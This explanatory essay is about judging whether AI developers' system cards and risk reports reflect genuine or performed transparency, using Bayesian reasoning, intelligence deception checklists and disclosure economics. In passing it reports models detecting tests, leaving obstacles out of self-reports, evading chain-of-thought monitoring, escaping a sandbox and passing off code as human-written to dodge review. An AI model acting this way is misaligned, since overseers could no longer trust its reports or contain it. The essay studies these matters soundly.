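# Telling genuine from performed transparency in voluntary disclosures

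## What it means for a disclosure to be genuine or performed

Organisations publish a lot of information about themselves that outsiders could not easily get any other way, such as a manufacturer's results from its own tests or an AI company's report on the dangers of its own model. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, so they have to judge the publisher as well as the report, and decide whether the organisation is showing them how things stand or managing the impression they get. Economists who study disclosure, intelligence analysts, arms inspectors and researchers on open government have developed ways of telling the two apart, and most of these also apply to AI developers.

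On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published a report of this kind, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one new model. It runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review whose author admits to skipping parts. Anthropic describes how it tested the model for help with biological weapons, skill at breaking into computers and misconduct of its own. It rated the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) "very low". It also published unfavorable results. The model's answers to users talking about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and in one episode the model tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

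The document's 319 pages show that the company put a lot of work into it, and the unflattering results show that it did not remove everything that made it look bad. But a firm that only wanted to look open would also have written something long, and might have left in a few bad results for credibility. The reader needs to know how differently a firm that really was open would have behaved, because reading the document more closely will not settle which kind of firm wrote it.

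### Definitions

Anthropic sells access to the model, so it is an interested party, meaning that it gains or loses depending on what readers conclude from its disclosure. Calling it an interested party doesn't accuse it of dishonesty, since a job applicant with an accurate CV is also an interested party.

Voluntary disclosure is information that an organisation publishes about itself while controlling what it releases, when and in what form. For AI developers, the term now has to include some disclosures that laws require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, names a compliance framework through which the company addresses California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Where a law requires a report but lets the developer choose much of the content, the developer's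 control over that content remains a problem.

Transparency is genuine when an organisation's disclosure is meant to let readers form an accurate view, even an unfavourable one. It is performed when the disclosure is meant to make the organisation look open while keeping readers from an unfavourable conclusion, even if every statement in it is true. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that the legal scholar Evelyn Douek has used the phrase "transparency theater" for the reports that online platforms issue about their moderation.

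*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) uses a related term from Ren and colleagues (2024), "safetywashing", for creating an appearance of safety through disclosures or metrics that do little for actual safety. Safetywashing and performed transparency overlap largely but not completely, because a firm with a safe product can still hide an embarrassing result, and a firm can publish complete, honest data on a measure that has little to do with safety.

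### Four properties that readers confuse

When people call a report "honest", they may mean that it is sincere (its authors believed it), correct (its statements are true), complete (it leaves out nothing relevant) or useful (it helped readers decide something). A report can have any of these qualities without the others.

Suppose a firm tries ten ways of getting its model to help with a weapon. The model refuses in seven and complies in three, and the firm publishes only the seven. The published results are accurate, and the engineer who wrote them up may be sincere, unaware that a manager dropped the other three. The disclosure is still performed, because the manager chose its contents to keep readers from reaching the unfavourable conclusion.

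Real cases are harder to judge because outsiders seldom know what the firm left out. When Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, the model card listed the share of training data from each source, including 67% from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from its own products. NTIA used the two disclosures to show how uneven such documents are, and complained that readers cannot "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". Meta presumably knew what it had trained Llama 2 on, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the missing detail. Fear of lawsuits or competitors would explain the change just as well as a wish to manage readers' opinion of the model.

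A complete disclosure also describes the circumstances of a test. A 95% refusal rate is more reassuring if the testers had a month with the model than if they had an afternoon. *Audit Cards* (2025) therefore proposes a standard format in which evaluators would report background, design choices and justifications alongside their results.

Sincere authors can be misled, and in AI testing the model itself may mislead them. Developers put a model into an invented situation and record its behaviour. If the model detects the test, it may act differently in real use, so a tester could record exactly what happened and still give readers a false picture. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more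 often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The same result can also come from a model's omissions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A safety team that relies on a model's account of its own work could publish such an omission without noticing.

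Sincerity does not guarantee that an estimate will last. In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. The revision does not prove the June estimate wrong, but a reader in June could have been right about Anthropic's good faith and still have ended up more confident than Anthropic was by September.

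A card's usefulness depends on who is reading it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists users, regulators and external researchers as the audience for such cards. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long cards were important but did not serve users or affected communities. Most people also read only the summary of a long card. The summary of Anthropic's June card gave the misalignment risk as "low" while a later section gave it as "very low", and the company corrected the summary after sixteen days. The error made Anthropic look slightly worse, so it was unlikely to have been deliberate, but people who read only the summary in that time got the wrong risk level.

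### The documents AI developers publish

The oldest type is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The developer's staff write it, normally for a model's release, and describe the model's intended uses, measured performance, data and limitations. System cards originally described whole systems, in which several models may work together. Researchers at Meta published a proposal under that name in 2022. According to the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), "system card" is now the common label for leading AI companies' reports on the properties and risks of their latest releases, and many people use it interchangeably with "model card".

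The developer remains the main author even when outsiders contribute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a testing organisation. Anthropic states in its September card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, but not always. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. How readers should interpret such silence is a separate problem. A card can also change after release, and both Anthropic's June card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) include change logs.

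A safety framework is a company's policy, written in advance and revised from time to time, on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. Readers can then check a later system card against these commitments.

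A risk report argues how much danger a developer's systems pose and gives the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its case on misalignment on eight numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company then lists ways the case could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A safety case is a developer's argument that its system is safe enough. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicts that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones and make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. The prediction has no data behind it so far, but it is plausible because people asked to show that something is safe tend to stop looking once they have enough evidence of safety.

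Incident reports come last, after something has gone wrong. The developer usually writes them, sometimes because an outsider noticed the problem first, and may include them in another document. In the September card, Anthropic reports that an external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Both this account and the incident's low severity rating come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the incident is judged.

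### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the basic inference. In its odds form,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the actor is genuine divided by the probability that it is performing. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the actor is genuine divided by the probability of seeing it if the actor is performing. The probability that the actor is genuine equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

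Suppose a reader thinks a firm is equally likely to be genuine or performing. The firm publishes a polished safety report, as 95% of genuine firms and 80% of performing firms would. Genuine firms are about 1.19 times as likely to publish one (0.95 / 0.80), so the reader's belief that the firm is genuine rises from 50% to 54%. If the firm instead publishes a test that its product failed, which 40% of genuine firms and 5% of performing firms would do, genuine firms are 8 times as likely to do so and the reader's belief rises from 50% to 89%. A reader who starts at 20% ends with a lower belief than the first reader in both cases.

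| Evidence | If genuine | If performing | Likelihood ratio | Belief from 50% | Belief from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished safety report | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 23% |
| Published failed test | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% | 67% |

These figures are hypothetical. Most genuine firms in the example do not publish a failed test, but publishing one is still much the better evidence that a firm is genuine, because performing firms so rarely do it. How common an act is among honest actors matters less than how many dishonest ones would copy it. The second number is the hard one to estimate, and the checklists that intelligence analysts use to detect deception are one attempt to do so.

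The same reasoning applies to each statement in a disclosure. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the GPT-6.2 models are its most capable releases for cybersecurity tasks. This warns of a risk but also advertises the models, so a firm performing transparency would readily publish it. OpenAI also reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer). That admission would attract few customers, so it is stronger evidence of genuine transparency.

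Readers go wrong most easily when they combine evidence. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the type of firm. Multiplying the ratios for ten polished chapters, at 1.19 each, would raise a reader's estimate from 50% to 85%. But a performing firm with the money to polish one chapter will polish all ten, so the ten together are little more informative than one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* suggests that layering could help, where a model card has to agree with the developer's use policy and licence. This makes selective disclosure harder to sustain, but the documents aren't independent evidence because the same developer writes all of them. The outside audits that the paper also recommends come closer to being independent.

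The ratios also shift once performing firms learn that admitting a failure wins trust, because they will then find a harmless failure to admit. If 30% of them do this instead of 5%, the published failure in the example raises a reader's confidence that the disclosure is genuine to only 57%.

The two-type model also simplifies by treating a firm as a single actor. Testers, lawyers, executives and communications staff all influence what a firm discloses, and they want different things. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected strongly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Days earlier METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated a speed-up inside Anthropic of about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, though for a different internal model. A day after the release, Anthropic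 updated its S-1, the registration filing for a share offering, to state that it had met the research threshold in its own safety framework, based on what it expected from future models. The card's statement and the filing's can both be true, since the card's concerns the current model and the filing's includes expected ones. Still, someone who read only the card would have formed a calmer impression than someone who read the filing.

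In the same review, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons. Judging such a document part by part is sensible, because "Is this company honest?" is usually too broad a question to answer well. Readers can instead judge how genuine a particular disclosure is, or even a single chapter of it.

### The two errors

How sure a reader should be before relying on a disclosure depends on how much harm would come from believing a performance and how much from dismissing an honest report. If F is the harm from relying on a performance, D is the harm from dismissing an honest report, and p is the probability that the disclosure is genuine, then relying on it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F and dismissing it has an expected harm of p × D. Relying is therefore the better choice when p is greater than F / (F + D). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and even the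 polished report is just above it. If F is nine times D, the threshold is 90%, and the published failed test, at 89%, is just below it. A regulator and a casual user can therefore assign the same probability to a report being genuine and rightly act differently on it.

When people believe a performed disclosure, they remain exposed to a danger that the firm knew about or deliberately avoided finding. Customers use the product where they shouldn't, and officials postpone rules they would otherwise have written. The firm also learns that the performance worked.

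The harm from dismissing an honest report is easier to overlook, because the reader feels prudent. Honest reports often contain bad news, and a reader who dismisses Anthropic's June card as a performance also dismisses its warning about conversations on suicide. Developers also have less reason to keep publishing their failures if readers treat those disclosures with the same scorn as a glossy brochure, while critics have nothing to quote from a rival that published nothing.

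## How intelligence analysts test a source for deception

Intelligence services depend on informants whose claims they often cannot check, and some of those informants work for the other side. Analysts have therefore developed routines for estimating the probability that someone who was performing would have produced the same evidence, which is the hardest number in Bayes' rule to estimate. They grade each report as it arrives, go through checklists for signs of deception, and compare rival explanations side by side. Most of these routines use words rather than the numbers Bayes' rule requires.

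### Grading the source and the information separately

Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information, and any letter can go with any number. The definitions below condense NATO's standard of January 2003, which Valentina Dragos transcribed in a working group's online forum.

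| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: it certainly has a different origin from what analysts already hold |
| B | Usually reliable: a good record, with some doubt in the particular case | 2 | Probably true: its independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make it likely |
| C | Fairly reliable: occasional past use, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, but it fits the target's known behaviour |
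| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: it tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: it contradicts earlier reports or known behaviour |
| F | Cannot be judged: no past use | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

When a usually reliable informant passes on something that nobody can assess, the report is rated B6. An F means that the source's reliability can't be judged, not that the source is unreliable. An AI developer that has never published a system card should be rated F, because readers have no record to judge it by.

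The standard requires graders to judge the two aspects independently because a single middling grade could describe either a trusted source with an implausible story or a known liar whose story others confirm. In the first case, the analyst should find out how the source came to know such a thing, and in the second, whether the people confirming the story got it from the liar. Merging the grades can also lead to double counting. For example, a grader might mark a claim "probably true" because the source has a good reputation, and a later analyst might then give the report extra weight because of that same reputation.

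In its September card, Anthropic credited an external testing partner with seeing Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. The public has the partner's observation only through Anthropic, so a strict grader would not count it as confirmation and would withhold grade 1 until the partner published its own account.

Grades 3, 4 and 5 on the number scale depend on how well a report fits what analysts already believe about the target. A lie written to match those beliefs therefore starts with a better grade than a surprising truth.

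### A good record made from true reports

The letter scale rests mostly on past performance, and a patient opponent can build a good record in order to deceive. During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's security service, captured or recruited the German agents in Britain and used them against Germany. A committee under the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman decided what they would report. In *The Double-Cross System* (1972), Masterman described how the committee had the agents send true information so that the Germans would believe them when they later sent false information.

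The best known was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who invented a network of sub-agents and collected German pay for them. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, he posted an accurate warning about a convoy. The letter was postmarked before the landings but arrived after them, and his German handlers praised the report and regretted the delay. In the early hours of 6 June 1944 he was ready to warn them of the Normandy invasion, again too late for them to use the warning. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces around Calais for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

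Garbo's earlier reports proved accurate whenever the Germans checked them against events, because the British had chosen reports that would pass such checks. Asking other agents in Britain would have helped little, since the same committee was writing their reports too. Garbo had earned a high letter for reliability under the Admiralty code, and his false report about Calais could have earned a good number for credibility because it fitted what German commanders expected.

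Accuracy on checkable points is weak evidence about the points that outsiders cannot check. If an AI developer reports its scores on public tests correctly, this shows that the firm is careful, but a firm that was managing its image would also get them right, because anyone can rerun those tests. Readers learn more when a statement they could not check at the time later proves accurate.

### Four checklists for deception

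*A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), the CIA's handbook of analytic techniques, opens with the difficulty of understanding foreign actors who may be concealing their intentions, capabilities or both. In their handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Richards Heuer, a veteran CIA officer, and Randolph Pherson set out four checklists, each with an acronym, for deciding whether deception is likely.

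**Motive, opportunity and means (MOM)** is about the possible deceiver. The analyst works through five questions:

- What are the actor's goals, and would a deception serve them?
- Through which channels could the actor feed information to us?
- What would the actor suffer if we found out?
- Would the actor have to give up sensitive true information to make the channel believable?
- Can the actor see whether the deception is working?

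In 1944 the British could have answered all five questions. They wanted to keep German troops away from Normandy, and they controlled the agents. Exposure was a serious risk, because if the Germans had known an agent was lying about Calais, the lie would have pointed them to Normandy. To keep the agents credible, the British had to give the Germans some true reports. British codebreakers provided feedback by reading the messages in which German intelligence officers discussed their agents.

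An AI company also has goals that a reassuring report would serve, such as raising money or avoiding regulation. It owns the channel and can follow the reaction in the press and in its sales. It may have to admit some unwelcome results to be believed. Only the answer to the question about exposure differs much from one company to another.

To check **past opposition practices (POP)**, the analyst asks whether the actor has deceived before and whether the present situation fits the pattern. If it does not, the analyst looks for precedents elsewhere, and failing that, for changed circumstances that would explain deception now. Many AI developers have a short record, so precedents from other companies are useful. Volkswagen, a large, regulated manufacturer, deceived its testers for years by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust until the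 test ended. Changed circumstances might be a share offering or a rival's launch.

**Manipulability of sources (MOSES)** concerns whoever brings the information, who may be entirely honest. Analysts ask whether the possible deceiver could control or manipulate the source, what basis there is for thinking the source reliable, whether its access to the information is direct or indirect, and how good its record is.

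The Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp for Jews in German-occupied Czechoslovakia, shows why the question about access needs care. Maurice Rossel, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross, went there with two Danish officials on 23 June 1944. The Danish government had pressed for a visit after the Germans deported several hundred Jews from Denmark to the camp. The SS spent months preparing. It made prisoners paint house fronts and plant gardens, and in May it deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz to make the camp look less crowded. The visitors followed a fixed route under SS escort, and the head of the Jewish council had to pose as the town's mayor. Rossel wrote a favourable report that described an almost normal town and repeated the assurance that nobody was sent on to other camps. That autumn the SS deported some 18,000 more prisoners to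 Auschwitz.

The SS chose what Rossel saw and whom he could question. A hurried analyst would have missed this and ticked "reliable" and "direct access", because Rossel represented a neutral organisation and reported what he had seen himself. It is therefore useful to ask who controlled the source's access. An outside tester of an AI model has the same problem, though the stakes are very different, if the developer chooses the version, the hours and the permitted questions. The tester can report honestly and competently and still cover only what the developer prepared.

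**Evaluation of evidence (EVE)** is about the information itself. The analyst asks these questions:

- Is the reporting accurate, and has someone checked the whole chain, including translations?
- Does the critical evidence check out, including evidence from the source's own sources?
- Does one kind of reporting conflict with another?
- Do other sources corroborate it?
- Is anything missing that one would expect to see?

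In a system card, information passes from the test logs through the evaluation team to the summary that most people read. The last step failed in Anthropic's June card, where the summary and a later section gave different risk levels. The original source may be the model itself, whose account of a task can leave out obstacles.

EVE's final question, about missing evidence, is the easiest one in the four checklists to misjudge. Evidence can be missing because someone is hiding it, because someone lost it, or because it never existed.

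### When the suspicion was wrong

In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give a full account of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. On 7 December Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages and maintained that it had no such weapons. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections of chemical and biological weapons, told the Council that most of the declaration repeated earlier documents and that it left old questions unresolved, including what had happened to anthrax and nerve agent that Iraq claimed to have destroyed. The United States government treated the gaps as proof of concealment and invaded Iraq in March 2003.

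The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles, only some old munitions left over from before 1991. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and that there were no credible signs of renewed production. The declaration was right on the question that mattered most to the governments reading it, but it was not honest and complete, since Iraq had breached other limits, including those on missile range.

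All four checklists would have pointed to deception. Saddam Hussein's government had a motive to hide weapons, had deceived inspectors through the first half of the 1990s, could intimidate any scientist the inspectors interviewed, and could not produce the expected records. The Admiralty code would have done no better, because it gives its worst grade, E5, to an unreliable source that contradicts everything previously reported.

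According to the Iraq Survey Group, the records were missing because Iraq had carried out much of the destruction secretly and kept poor accounts of it. Hussein was also trying to persuade the UN that he had no weapons while keeping Iran unsure whether he did, so his behaviour made little sense to anyone who assumed he had a single audience.

The political scientist Robert Jervis examined the failure in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He thought the analysts had drawn a reasonable conclusion from Iraq's record, one more plausible at the time than the truth. He faulted them mainly for being too certain and not examining their own reasoning. When searches found nothing, they took this as a sign that Iraq hid things well, and seldom as evidence that there was nothing to find. Jervis doubted that better methods would have led them to the right answer, though with those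 methods they should have expressed less confidence.

Heuer advised analysts not to dismiss deception merely because they see no sign of it, since a competent deceiver leaves few signs. That advice would have helped the Germans with Garbo. Applied to Iraq without limit, it makes a suspicion of deception impossible to refute, so an analyst needs to decide before the evidence comes in what would count against deception.

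### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The method most often recommended for this is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed in the 1970s and described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). People tend to pick the likeliest explanation and look for support, and they usually find some. In a checklist for analysts, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he warned them not to be misled by the amount of evidence behind a favoured idea, because the same evidence may fit other ideas too. ACH makes the analyst try to disprove each hypothesis instead. It has eight steps:

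1. List all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including anything that is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Revise the matrix, and remove items that fit every hypothesis equally well.
5. Rank the hypotheses by the evidence against them. The one with the least against it leads.
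6. Work out which few items carry the result, and what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including those that did not lead.
8. Name future observations that would change the conclusion.

Suppose Norvale, an invented AI developer, publishes a safety report stating that its new model refused 97% of requests for help in making a dangerous pathogen. Norvale may be open and right. It may be open but mistaken, having reported everything it found using tests that missed the problem. Or the report may be managed, meaning that its transparency is performed. In the matrix, C means consistent (0 points), I means inconsistent (1 point) and II means strongly inconsistent (2 points).

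| Evidence | Open and right | Open but mistaken | Managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is 200 pages long | C | C | C |
| Norvale will sell shares next month | C | C | C |
| Norvale states that its testers had only two days | C | C | I |
| An outside laboratory, given a month, gets help in 30% of attempts | II | C | C |
| The laboratory receives the records of all Norvale's tests, and they match the report | C | C | II |
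| Norvale replaces its figure with the laboratory's within a week | I | C | I |
| **Points against** | **3** | **0** | **4** |

"Open but mistaken" is the leading hypothesis. The share sale, which a suspicious reader would mention first, drops out in step 4 because Norvale would be selling shares whether or not its report was honest. A motive is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't help the analyst choose among the three hypotheses.

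Step 6 shows how much the conclusion depends on the test records. If Norvale had picked which records to hand over, the match would fit a managed report just as well, and the points against "managed" would fall from four to two. The remaining two are that Norvale admitted the short test and corrected the figure quickly, and a clever firm could do both without giving up much. So the analyst's next job is to find out whether the laboratory received all the records.

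A point count also differs from a probability. Suppose the laboratory's result has nearly ruled out "open and right", and the reader began by thinking Norvale six times as likely to be managing its report as to be openly mistaken. If all the evidence is 12 times as probable from a mistaken firm as from one managing its report, the odds for "mistaken" become 12 to 6, or 67%. Without the records, the remaining evidence might be only twice as probable from a mistaken firm. The odds would then be 2 to 6, or 25%, and the reader should believe that the report is managed. The matrix still puts "mistaken" ahead by two points, because ACH leaves out what the reader knew beforehand.

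Analysts can also be biased toward finding deception. A deceiver can in principle produce almost any evidence, so a determined analyst can turn every I under "managed" into a C by arguing that Norvale admitted the short test to look candid, corrected the figure for the good publicity, and forged the records. No evidence can then count against "managed", which is roughly what happened with Iraq. A reasonable safeguard is to let the analyst change such a mark only after stating what the trick would have cost the firm and how many people would have had to take part.

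### How well the methods work

Analysts have used these methods for decades with very little evidence that they work. The US National Research Council's *Field Evaluation in the Intelligence and Counterintelligence Context* (2010) summarises a workshop on behavioural techniques for intelligence work. Speakers repeatedly said that none of the techniques under discussion had undergone a careful field evaluation, though this was not a formal finding of the Council. Neil Thomason of the University of Melbourne said that ACH had a "cult-like status" among analysts but that the evidence for it was scant. He thought it might help some people with some problems and harm others, and that hardly anyone had tried to find out.

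In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reported one of the better attempts to test this method (ACH). They randomly assigned half of 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to half a day of ACH training. All 50 then judged which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, using twelve pieces of evidence, how common each was in every tribe, and the tribes' shares of the population. Under Bayes' rule, the most probable tribe was Conda, at 46%.

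In the ACH group 9 of 25 analysts chose Conda, against 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer, so the training made no detectable difference to accuracy. It did change how they worked:

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each item separates the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
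| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The Norvale example shows the same neglect of population shares. Only five of the trained analysts ranked the hypotheses solely by the evidence against them, as ACH requires. Most added up the evidence on both sides, so the experiment measured ACH as people practise it after a short course. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, used the same analysts' probability estimates and found that the ACH group's estimates were less coherent and slightly less accurate than the untrained group's.

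These results bear only indirectly on deception. In the scenario, the captive had taken a truth serum, so the analysts knew that his answers were accurate, and they were given the hypotheses. A real analyst has to think of the right hypothesis. Jervis saw this as the problem with the Iraq analysis, and it is the step where listing alternatives might help most. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. Their argument is persuasive about the scoring but less so about the listing of alternatives. None of these experiments tested MOM, POP, MOSES or EVE.

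Analysts can instead apply Bayes' rule directly, but this has its own risks. In a 1969 experiment that the National Research Council recounts, five analysts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China's nuclear facilities. Four of them moved towards the correct answer, that it would not, faster with Bayesian updating than by intuition. The fifth, who had probably misapplied the method, still calculated a 75% chance of war at the end of September, when his intuitive estimate had dropped almost to zero.

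Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested how 37 US Army captains finishing an intelligence course interpreted the Admiralty grades. Only ten treated the letter and number scales as independent. The others assumed that a report with a high letter would also have a high number, and 24 of the 37 admitted that they could not truly judge the two separately. Samet also cites an Army field exercise in which 74% of all ratings were B2 and 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on). When nearly every grade is a matching pair, the number adds almost nothing to the letter.

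The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. Their estimates of the chance that a report from a "not usually reliable" source was true ranged from 15% to 70%. They agreed closely on how to rank the combinations of source and information ratings, and they gave the information more weight than the source. On average they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) a 75% chance of being true, against 38% for an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5). Samet proposed replacing the two ratings with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known, including the source's record. A reader eventually has to reach such a number, but keeping the source and the information separate until then lets others see which of the two the judgement rests on.

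### From enemies to companies

Intelligence analysts developed these methods for enemy sources, and a company's deception is harder to hide. Wartime Britain could run its double agents from a small committee, under secrecy laws and with staff who wanted the deception to succeed. An AI developer employs many people, some of whom joined because they worry about the technology, and they can object, resign or talk to a journalist. Its customers use the product every day and notice when it does not match the description. The law also requires some disclosures and punishes some false ones, especially statements to investors. Exposure is therefore more likely and more damaging for a developer than it was for Masterman's committee. For companies, MOM's question about risk deserves more weight than its other four questions, which nearly every developer would answer the same way.

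These restraints work much better against invention than against omission. Forging a test result requires several people to lie and keep lying, while leaving out three results of ten may take only one manager and an editor who doesn't ask about them. Customers notice when a model writes bad code, but most will never try to make a pathogen with it, so they can't check that part of the report. Laws against false statements are less effective against true statements chosen for their effect. MOSES and EVE are therefore the more useful checklists for companies, because they cover who controlled what the outsider saw, and what is missing.

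Companies also make honest mistakes, and none of the four checklists accounts for them. After Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in September, a reader looking for deception could have taken the lower June figure as a false reassurance. The revision fits a company that was open but mistaken at least as well. But the evidence doesn't clearly distinguish the two, because the incidents behind the revision had already come to light, and a firm managing its image would also have found the old figure hard to keep.

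The rarer deception is, the more often a suspicious reader will be wrong. The workshop's participants heard about a handheld lie detector, the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System, which American soldiers used in Iraq and Afghanistan. In three simulated trials, its operators correctly flagged 75 of 109 guilty people and wrongly flagged 19 of 117 innocent ones. If one in ten of the people questioned is lying, only about a third of those flagged will be liars, even if the device works as well in the field as in the trials. Nobody had tested whether it does. A checklist that nearly every company fails would do worse, since it would flag honest companies about as often as deceptive ones.

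According to a speaker at the workshop, the Army used the device to decide whom to question further, and a person who passed still faced later tests. The checklists are also suited to deciding whom to question further. Readers have good reason to ask a developer for its records if it has a share offering under way, fully controls its testers' access and has left out a result they would expect to see. They should not judge its honesty until they have seen its answer.

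## What an omitted or late disclosure tells the reader

If a developer doesn't answer when readers ask for a missing result, or answers months later, its silence is still evidence. Economists have worked out how much that silence should change a reader's view under different conditions. In the simplest case, readers should assume the worst about anything a firm leaves out. Real cases are more complicated, mainly because readers often can't tell whether the firm had anything to publish.

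### Why silence can mean the worst

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that economists now call unraveling. Suppose many firms sell products whose quality runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each firm knows its own number and can either publish proof of it or say nothing. Readers try to estimate quality accurately, and every firm wants the highest estimate it can get.

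At first, readers have no reason to think a silent firm is better or worse than average, so they rate it 50. A firm at 80 would be rated 30 points too low if it stayed silent, so it publishes, as does every other firm above 50. The firms still silent now lie between 0 and 50, so readers lower their estimate to 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then do better by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 12.5, and this repeats until only a firm at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Firms that foresee this will publish at once.

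Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that readers cannot settle on any estimate above zero for the quality of silent firms. If they did, only firms at or below that estimate would stay silent. The average quality of those firms would be lower than the estimate, so readers would have to lower it again.

The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The firm has the evidence, and readers know that it does.
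- Publishing costs nothing.
- The firm cannot publish false evidence.
- Readers are sceptical enough to draw the right conclusion from silence.

The process stops early if publishing is costly. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, a firm publishes only if doing so raises readers' estimate of it by at least the cost. If publishing costs 10 points on the scale above, firms below 20 stay silent and readers put them at 10. A firm at 20 would gain 10 points by publishing, which just covers the cost. If the cost reaches 50 points, no firm publishes and readers learn nothing from silence. For an AI developer, the staff time for a system card costs little compared with the model, but the card may also help rivals, which could cost far more.

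### When the firm may have nothing to publish

Ronald Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that the firm always has the evidence. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. In these models, a silent firm may have a bad result or no result at all, and a firm with no result cannot credibly prove that it has none.

Let p be the probability that a firm has evidence, and let quality run evenly from 0 to 1. Firms with evidence stay silent if their quality is below some threshold t. The silent firms are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − p of all firms has no evidence, with an average quality of ½, and a share p × t has evidence and hides it, with an average quality of t/2. The average quality of a silent firm is

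[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this average has to equal t. Rearranging gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

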